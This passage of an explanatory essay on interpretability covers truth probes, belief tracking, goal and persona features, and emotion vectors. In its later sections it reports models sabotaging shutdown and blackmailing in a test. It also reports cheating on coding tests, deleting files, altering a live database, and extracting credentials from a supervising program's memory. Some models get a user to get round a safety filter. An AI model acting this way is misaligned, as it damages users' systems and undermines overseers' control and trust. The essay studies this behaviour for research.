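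The balance between the two directions also changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G for about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative sentences misclassified nearly every negated one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about a third, close to the case in the table. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and the same kind of probe classified negated sentences well. Having two directions may therefore be a stage in how a model works out whether a sentence is true.

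This history favours the view that the tools were faulty. The models could process negation, and the probes failed because of the sentences they were trained on and the layers researchers chose.

Wording can cause a probe to make errors in other ways too. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with a classifier that uses only the words in each statement. After training on comparisons between numbers, the probes classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations correctly, while the word-only classifier got 49%. But after training on "larger than" statements and testing on "smaller than" statements, the word-only classifier got 0%, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false. On the same test, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% and the one for a 70-billion-parameter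 model got 55%.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves, then tried to read the colour of the tile on each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, and the researchers needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later labelled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes then worked well.

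The arithmetic resembles that of negation. Let m be 1 if a tile belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let s be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The tile is black when m × s is 1. If the network stores m along a direction d, a black tile adds d to the activation on Black's turns and subtracts it on White's. Over a game these cancel, leaving no direction for "black", so a linear probe finds almost nothing. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining m and s.

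The network's record of the board was simple, but in terms that suit a network that always has to predict the next player's move. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that there was no record, or, with only the nonlinear probe, that it was very complicated. The concern that Friedman and Duede raise about ambiguous labels is more serious for truth, because an Othello board has only a few sensible descriptions, while many properties fit the same "true" and "false" labels.

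### How far a truth direction reaches

A direction that works for one subject may fail for another, even after researchers include negations. Azizian (2025) argues in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that the directions separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones have little in common across tasks. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between simple facts about cities, but not from those facts to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on the counting statements scored 0.82 on them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the activations contained some information about which were true. A probe trained on an easier version, with two cities, scored 0.57.

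The best truth direction also depends on the surrounding text. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the best direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the same facts without the question. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, report that directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

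Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, suggest that a model has directions for truth ranging from general to specific, and that a probe learns whichever mix of them fits its training examples. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five subjects (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lying, scoring around 0.55. A probe trained on all the subjects together, including sycophancy, did well on every one. So a general direction exists, though training on a single subject may not find it.

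To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions on their own. They then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as a lie. But the model might have sincerely changed its mind, as a person might on hearing from an expert, and in that case a truth probe should not have flagged the answer. A probe trained on these examples can identify them, but it might be detecting deference rather than dishonesty. To separate the two, researchers would need cases where the model switches its answer for the user and then acts on its original one.

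Training a model as an assistant seems to make its sycophantic lying harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before this training and 0.62 afterwards.

A direction can also be easy to read without guiding what the model does. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answered factual questions, and measured the ratio of its probability for the right answer to its probability for a plausible wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues also point out that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which may be why it did badly on a purely factual test. The direction specific to sycophancy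 did even worse. Still, one record would have to meet both the uniformity condition and the use condition, and the general direction, which best meets the first, did poorly on the second.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, with more favourable results. They found strong accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and probe directions that were consistent across subjects if the training data was varied enough. Steering along these directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. The evidence was most encouraging for individual attention heads. They conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, models can have beliefs.

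Because of these failures, researchers building truth probes now include negations, train on many subjects and test at many layers. Ying and colleagues recommend the most varied training data possible, but warn that a probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

### Checking that a banana is yellow

Even if a model represents truth fairly uniformly, it might use one process to recall a fact and another to check it. Anthropic's banana experiment, which Batson had in mind when comparing a model to a book, bears on this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Claude answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered "No". They expected Claude to recall the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but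 found no clear evidence that it did.

Two groups of attention heads compared the banana directly with the stated colour. Concordance heads respond when the two fit and activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". Discordance heads respond when the two clash and activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". To test this, Kamath and colleagues used the prompt about yellow bananas but weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to the banana, the discordance heads attended more, and Claude's answer changed to "No".

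Turning a "No" into a "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, so more checks have to pass for Claude to accept it. People can similarly reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without working out the answer, because the number is far too big.

The same heads helped Claude judge "18+5=23?". They seemed to match the 5 with a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, and again there was no clear sign that Claude had worked out the sum first.

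Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and it is narrower than Batson's summary. They traced how Claude checks a statement about bananas, and relied partly on other research to argue that models use different mechanisms to check answers and to produce them. Both mechanisms might still depend on the same banana features, so they need not amount to two records. A direct test would be to edit the model until it named blue as the colour of a banana, and then see whether it still agreed that bananas are yellow. If it did, there would be no single answer to what the model believes about bananas.

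### What Anna believes about the cup

Models also have to keep track of what others believe. In a story, for example, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, without either seeing what the other does. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues reported that Llama-3-70B answers questions about such stories using a mechanism that works like a set of pointers.

As the model reads the story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance, such as "first character" or "second object". At the word "beer", it stores the labels for Bob and the bottle alongside the drink's own label, "first drink". When a question asks what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to find the matching place in the story and retrieve the label "first drink". It then uses that label to retrieve the word "beer". If the story mentions that Bob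 watched Carla, another label connects Bob to what Carla did.

In computing terms, this is looking something up by its address. The model assembles Bob's belief when the question requires it. This is less like the everyday idea of a belief, in which Bob's view of the bottle is a single stored item with its own content.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied stories in which a character is wrong, such as one where Anna believes that a red cup is blue. They found that models use the same "slot" for the colour whether the question is about Anna's belief or about reality, and a separate routing mechanism selects between the two. They located the slot using questions about beliefs and swapped its contents during questions about reality, and also did the reverse. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the swap moved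 the answer 87–95% of the way to the new colour, compared with 3% for a baseline. The routing mechanism for belief hardly affected answers about reality, and vice versa.

A probe that found "blue" in this slot would therefore not show whether the model was treating blue as Anna's opinion or as the truth. This illustrates Chalmers's point that a content does not determine the attitude towards it. Even the colour the model treats as real is real only in the story. The model accepts it for the sake of the question, which is closer to a lawyer's working assumption than to a belief.

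### Predicting choices from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict what a model would do, without examining its internals. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. They asked a model 16 separate questions about each case. Three were different ways of asking how likely the event was, and 13 called for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

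Their statistical model gives each case one number, z, between 0 and 1, for how strongly the language model believes that the event is real. For a decision between acting and not acting, it assumes:

logit(probability of acting) = α + β logit(z)

The logit of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). Smolin and Wilder fit α and β separately for each question and require β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes acting more likely. They then estimate z from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the others.

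Many of the decisions came in matched sets. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, told that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won two points if the event was real and lost one otherwise. For someone trying to get the best result on average, these are the same decision. A 40% degree of belief is enough to act on in all three, since the bet gains 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average. A 25% degree of belief is too low, since the bet then loses 0.25 points on average.

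For the most capable of the nine models, z predicted the missing answers well. The predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly (guessing would get 50%) and explained 60–90% of the variance. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve them. They remained accurate for subjects and ways of posing the decision that the statistical model had not been fitted to. The probabilities that the best models gave when asked directly had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability if the decision was a bet.

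These results also help address Friedman and Duede's worry that a model might accept a claim without believing it. Acceptance should change with the stakes. In the strongest models, changing the stakes moved the model's threshold for acting to roughly where the instructions set it, while the same z still predicted the answers. A belief should behave this way, although the stakes were only points and hypothetical errors.

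This is the best evidence so far that some models behave as if they keep one record, at least about a particular case. But all 16 questions about a case concerned the same event, so the study does not show that one internal state covers many subjects. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also studied only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. A bigger limit for an auditor is that z comes entirely from the model's answers, so a model that lied consistently about a patient would produce a coherent z for a belief it did not have.

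A belief may also belong to one conversation and not to the whole model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers on a case came from differences in the reasoning it had written.

### Whether fragmented beliefs are still beliefs

Philosophers can still argue that nobody has found a belief inside a model. A good probe shows that the activations encode some property that usually accompanies truth, and researchers have no complete list of such properties to rule out. Steering seems to offer better evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain while pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably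 using the record. But in most tasks researchers do not know what the model is trying to do, and an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true beliefs to produce quite different answers. Marks and Tegmark's test avoided this problem by having the model label statements as true or false, but a state that only controlled which label the model gave would also pass.

One possible reply is that people would also fail some of these conditions. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that human beliefs are fragmented, so the information a person can use depends on what they are doing. Many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", but will confirm at once that "dreamt" does. Recalling the word and checking it are different tasks for a person, much as naming a banana's colour and confirming it may be for Claude. If people have beliefs despite this fragmentation, the banana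 finding does not show that models lack them.

Talk of beliefs is useful only if it rules something out, and Wilder notes in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. A defender of fragmentation therefore has to say in advance which information the model will use in which setting, and then check whether it does. Smolin and Wilder's method could do this for choices by measuring how well a degree of belief estimated in one setting predicts behaviour in another.

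If a model keeps several separate records of what it takes to be true, the auditor also still has much of the original problem. A model that aimed to keep its users talking might often agree with claims it would otherwise treat as false, and probes trained on plain facts do worst on this kind of lie. The auditor would need to train a probe on examples of the model giving way to users, along with cases where the user gave it a good reason to change its answer. Otherwise the probe might flag the model for learning something new as well as for flattery.

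## Do goals, traits and emotions inside a model work as their names suggest?

Alice's belief that the office network is down will make her go elsewhere only if she also wants to send e-mail. Similarly, an auditor who knew everything a model takes to be true would still not know how the model would act on it. Researchers have found states inside models that they call goals, personas and emotions, and have steered many of them to see whether behaviour changes as the names suggest. Often it does, but some states have strong effects that nobody would have guessed from their names.

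### What a desire or an intention would have to do

Few researchers have looked for desires inside language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini proposed three conditions for desire in language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. As Friedman and Duede summarise them, a desire must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, it must have effects, and everyday generalisations about desire must be largely true of it. The main generalisation is close to Churchland's rule. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has effects, but it fails the third condition. Turning it up made Claude mention the bridge in every conversation, whereas a desire would lead to different actions depending on what Claude believed would work.

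The philosophers Cappelen and Dever use a longer list of features of desire, and a system needs only enough of them to count as having desires. Some are hard to apply to a network, such as taking pleasure in getting what one wants. Others suggest experiments. For example, a system that desires something tends to notice information that bears on it, so a model that wanted to keep its users talking should be unusually sensitive to signs that a user is about to leave.

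The philosopher Iwan Williams has set out five marks of an intention. He illustrates the first with an example in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*. If a fridge is empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should drop the belief, but someone who intends to put beer in it should do so.

- Directive function: the state's job is to make the world match its content.
- Distality: it can concern something far off, such as retirement.
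- Abstraction: it can leave the details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
- Commitment: it settles on one option and stays settled unless there is good reason to reconsider. A person can want both to eat cake and to lose weight, but an intention picks one.
- Planning: it leads to further intentions about means, and rules out plans that conflict with it.

Williams applied these marks to two kinds of state, output features (such as the "rabbit" feature in Claude's couplet) and function vectors. Eric Todd and colleagues found function vectors by giving models short lists of examples. A model that reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up" will continue with "down". Todd's team averaged the outputs of the attention heads that mattered most for this task and added the averages. When they inserted this sum while the model read the word "common" with no examples, the model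 answered "rare".

Both kinds of state fit the abstraction criterion well, since the vector for opposites does not specify any particular word. They also have some distality, but the evidence covers gaps of only about ten tokens, far shorter than the gap between planning to retire and retiring. Output features also fit the planning criterion well, because the "rabbit" feature influences the words that lead up to "rabbit".

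Directive function is less clear. A model writes nothing while it reads a prompt, so a function vector that is active then may only describe the text. It is also unclear what counts as a state's function. On one account, the heart's function is to pump blood because that is why hearts evolved. But much of a model's training consists of predicting text that people wrote, and a state that developed because it helped with prediction may direct the model's own writing only as a side effect.

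The comparison with human planning is weakest on commitment. "Rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were all active at once and all influenced the line. The model outputs a set of probabilities, and a separate step picks a word at random according to them, so the poem might end with "rabbit" only seven times in ten. Friedman and Duede's reply about backup plans could explain why several candidates are active, but a person with a backup plan does not usually choose between it and the original plan at random.

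*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the task representations researchers can transfer to a new prompt appear only at certain tokens, even though the task can be identified from the activations throughout. These representations also tend to cover one small, self-contained part of a task. Neither finding fits an intention that lasts from the start of a job to its end. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept are almost at right angles when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. "Give the opposite" may therefore be several states, one for each format, which weakens the case that function vectors represent abstract concepts. They also found other vectors that represent the concept more consistently across formats.

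### A network that looks for cheese

The clearest experiment on a goal used a much simpler network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always within five squares of the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the two routes divide at some square. Guessing that the mouse would always go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple formula based on three distances, such as that from the cheese to the corner, was right 82.4% of the time.

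Oddly, the straight-line distance from the dividing square to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps the mouse would have to take. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracts the mouse more than the length of the route alone would predict. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the surroundings determine which one it pursues.

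About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

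The researchers then raised one activation, out of 32,768, to mark an empty square. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct move on the way to the marked square and calculated the geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This averaged 0.647 over all squares in small mazes when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The mouse also sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

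Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representations of a goal, but the edit also resembles a change of belief. If someone persuades Alice that the network is down at her office and working at a café, she will go to the café, but she will want to send the e-mail just as much as before. A channel that marks the cheese's position could record where the cheese is, which later layers use to compute where to go, or it could equally represent where to go. In training, the mouse earned its reward by reaching the cheese, so the network never needed separate states for "the cheese is there" and "go there". To separate them, researchers would have to find an edit that makes the mouse avoid cheese while leaving its record of the cheese's position intact.

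Researchers still have no standard method for attributing goals to more complex agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose combining behavioural and internal evidence. They compare a language model's moves on a grid with the best possible moves, and also examine its internal representations.

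### Survival, or a job to finish

Researchers can be wrong about a model's goal when they infer it from behaviour alone. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like an attempt to survive.

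Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its written reasoning. When Gemini did not allow the shutdown, it wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. Its instructions were to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no indication of which mattered more. The team then varied the instructions.

| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
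|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and the machine will be wiped and Gemini replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The team counted actions other than sabotage, such as handing in the answers early, as failures to comply, so the low first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93% of runs. The last two rows are the most informative, because a drive to survive should be at least as strong when the model faces permanent replacement and should not disappear once the maths is finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions.

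Confusion about priorities is therefore the simpler explanation in this setting, but it may not fully explain the resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted shutdown to complete a task. Clearer instructions also made a large difference in those trials. But the models followed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. DeepMind's team accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain, and Gemini's reasoning often included speculation that the setup was a trick.

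A model that resists shutdown to finish its work calls for a different remedy from one that values its own survival. A developer can deal with the first by telling it that shutdown comes first, but the same instruction might do nothing to a model that valued its survival and had decided to hide this. Some who worry about AI risk would say that the distinction offers little comfort. They have a good point about the danger, because almost any task is easier to complete if nobody switches the model off, so a model can resist without valuing its survival.

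### Wanting to do harm and playing a villain

In 2025, researchers found that a model given extra training on insecure code also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other fields, and in models that had never had safety training. The paper traced the effect to a group of "misaligned persona" features. One of these, named the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect on behaviour. Adding it made a model misbehave, and removing it from a misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour.

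*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoder features before and after such training in four open models. Features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to get around a model's safeguards became more active, while features for safety and for being an assistant became less active. Steering a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

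The retrained model could be described as wanting to do harm or as playing a villain, and the two descriptions lead to different predictions. By Churchland's rule, a model that wanted to do harm would choose whatever it believed would do the most harm. It might answer an auditor's questions politely and save its efforts for a user it could hurt, and it would have a reason to resist retraining. A model playing a villain should behave as villains usually do in stories, where they sneer, boast and announce their plans to the hero, even when this ruins the plans. It should say wicked things to anyone who asks, including an auditor, and should stop when something brings back another character.

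The evidence so far fits a model playing a villain better than one that wants to cause harm. Sarcasm doesn't help a model that is trying to cause harm, and openly misaligned answers are a poor strategy for one. The OpenAI team also found that a little training on harmless data reversed the effect, even when the data had nothing to do with safety, which would be surprising if the first round of training had created a strong desire. But a model playing a villain can still be dangerous. If it controls a company's e-mail, a message that fits the character does the same damage as one that is part of a plan. Someone who thinks the character has desires will also say that there is a desire to do harm here, but that it belongs to the character.

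*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any bad training takes place and compares them with an equal number of random directions. This addresses the possible objection that researchers simply gave the name "villain" to whatever changed during the training. A different explanation is that bad training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, so that it has no clear villain to play. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as each of many characters would. If the Assistant still turns harmful, the change of character does not depend on losing the ability to keep characters apart.

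### Emotions without a lasting mood

Anthropic's study of emotions used states that researchers had defined in advance. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They then calculated a direction for each one:

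vector for "desperate" = average activation on the "desperate" stories − average activation across all the emotions

The researchers also removed directions that were prominent in neutral text. The resulting vectors were arranged much like human ratings of emotions. They varied most along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant, which had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. This did not surprise the researchers, since the emotion words alone might produce a similar arrangement.

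The vectors also respond to the meaning of a situation. When two prompts differ only in the dose of Tylenol a user reports taking, the "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers for a dangerous dose than for a safe one. The user says they feel great, so the vector cannot be reflecting the emotion the user expresses.

Under Churchland's rules, an emotion should also affect what its owner wants, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested Claude's preferences. They offered it pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as "be trusted with something important to someone" and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings", and used its choices to calculate Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low. The researchers then added each vector while Claude read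 half of the activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time against some rival, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

The vectors therefore do more than change vocabulary. But the researchers applied them to the words that described the activity, so the "hostile" vector may have made the activity seem hostile without giving Claude anything like a hostile feeling, just as a person can turn down an invitation because it sounds unfriendly without being angry.

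Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that stays continuously active in the Assistant throughout a conversation. At the end of a user's message, the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion in the message, and at the start of Claude's reply they reflect the coming reply. If a user says that AI makes them nervous, for example, the value of the "loving" vector rises as Claude prepares to answer. Across eight prompts chosen to separate the emotion in the message from that in the reply, the vectors' values at these two points had a correlation of only 0.11.

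Emotions from earlier in a text can still have an effect. In two versions of one prompt, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the late layers, the difference between the versions persisted through the description of the party and was large again just before Claude replied. Attention lets the model retrieve information from earlier words. An auditor who measured "desperate" at one word would therefore learn about that point in the text, and might find a quite different value a sentence later.

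The same study reports that emotion vectors affect how often Claude blackmails someone in a test scenario, flatters users or cheats on tasks. According to Claw Times, a news site, steering towards "desperate" increased the rate of blackmail and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Both effects match the vectors' names. The "desperate" vector also became more active each time Claude failed at a coding task with impossible requirements, and its activity peaked when Claude decided to exploit a loophole in the tests. When the researchers strengthened the vector themselves, Claude cheated more but wrote in a composed, methodical way, so a reader looking for desperation in its writing would have missed the cause.

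Preferences may belong to the character too. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes probes trained on the task choices of Google's Gemma-3-27b. The probes still worked when instructions gave Gemma a persona with different tastes. Steering along the probes' directions changed its choices only slightly, so those choices may depend mostly on something else.

### Peaceful and destructive

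In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes did serious damage while working on code. For instance, they deleted files without being asked, or changed a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it. The researchers cut off records of real cases just before the destructive act and let the model continue each one many times under different kinds of steering.

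Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased the number of destructive acts, while steering it toward "frustration" or "paranoia" reduced it. Most people would have guessed the reverse. Part of the explanation is that the model was less likely to do damage when it reasoned in writing before acting, and the pleasant emotions made it do so less often. Pleasant emotions were also higher than usual just before a destructive act when there was no steering. Anthropic suggests a comparison with people, who tend to brood and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood.

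The names of some other vectors were a good guide. "Cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist" all led to more thinking and less damage.

These findings seem to conflict with the blackmail result, where calm made Claude behave better. The two studies used different models, which may be the whole explanation. The effect of calm may also depend on how much thought the bad behaviour takes. Deleting a file takes none, so a relaxed model is more likely to do it. Blackmail needs a reason and a plan, which a calm model may be less likely to form. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, whether any emotion vector is safe will depend on the behaviour in question.

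### A feature that works in both directions

In another case from the card, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When it explained this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the memory.

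Going by the label, suppressing the feature could either stop the search, if the feature drives risky behaviour, or make the model more reckless, if the feature is a kind of warning. In the experiment, suppressing it reduced the search, because the model no longer considered looking in the program's memory and tried ordinary methods. Strengthening it also reduced the search. The model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

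Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose that the chance of a risky act is the chance that the model thinks of it, multiplied by the chance that it does not then refuse:

- feature suppressed: 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10
- feature slightly strengthened: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- feature greatly strengthened: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

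In some other settings the researchers did see this rise and fall, with moderate steering producing more bad behaviour and strong steering producing refusals. They also found that the ten emotion vectors closest to the feature were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, such as "disgusted". This is weak support, since even the closest vector had a similarity of only 0.13.

Researchers had named the feature after the texts that activate it, which doesn't reveal what the rest of the network does with it. An auditor who steered at a single strength might conclude that the feature causes risky behaviour, prevents it or has no effect. Anthropic's researchers could see the double effect because they steered in both directions and at several strengths.

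Moral labels may also not describe what a feature does. During one training task, a fault left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered this. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented the act as wrong. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but a second tool, which turns activations into short English descriptions, described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. The second tool's descriptions can include made-up details, so neither reading is certain. Guilt usually makes a person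 hesitate, confess or make amends, and the guilt feature would have to cause some of this behavior in the model for its name to describe its role.

Anthropic uses such features in monitoring to decide which records to examine. During training, its researchers picked out records on which a worrying feature was unusually active, then discarded those in which the model was only reading about the subject or writing fiction. People examined the most serious of the rest. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for the files that would be used to grade its work.

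A feature's label may not stay accurate during training, even if researchers have tested it by steering. Anthropic found that the effects of features often changed late in training, and that it was hard to trace a change in behaviour to a feature becoming more or less active. In some cases, searching the text of the training data was more useful because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour.

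## Can people grasp a concept for which they have no word?

Researchers can test whether a feature named "guilt" works like guilt, but some of a model's states may not match anything people have named. Chess is a good place to look for such states, because players have spent centuries naming what matters in a position.

### Where human chess concepts fade

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers trained probes for six concepts from chess teaching, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost (a knight deep in the opponent's territory, defended by a pawn). In the early layers, the probes recognised these concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.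 The researchers conclude that the deeper layers, which drive the model's strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

They also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. The probes' accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, although an outpost is the same thing in both games. They take this as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns. But the probes were trained only on standard positions, which may explain part of the drop.

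Low accuracy in a deep layer shows that a probe could not find the human concept there, but not that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it. By that layer, the model may have nearly computed its move and no longer need to represent who controls the centre. One of the three kinds of probe could use activations from the whole description of the board, yet it did worse than the two that used a single token, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from.

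A stronger chess program does not show the same decline. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) studied AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained entirely through self-play. The paper took human strategic concepts from the same collection of test positions. The directions it found for these concepts gave the right result in 92% of test comparisons in a late layer, and in 90% in the part of the network that proposes moves. The two networks differ in design and training, but evidently a network can play very well while human concepts remain readable almost to its output.

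### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues were mainly interested in concepts that people lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the line of play it rates highest. The researchers assumed that a concept might explain why it picked that line over a worse one. They therefore looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied:

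v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the worse line. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions can pass this test, so they chose one with as few large entries as possible. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, which made the concepts more likely to be advanced.

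They then filtered the candidates for teachability, which removed 97.6% of them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, this training helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

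The remaining concepts also had to be new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from human games through the network, and as many from AlphaZero's own games. They tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main patterns in each set of activations:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

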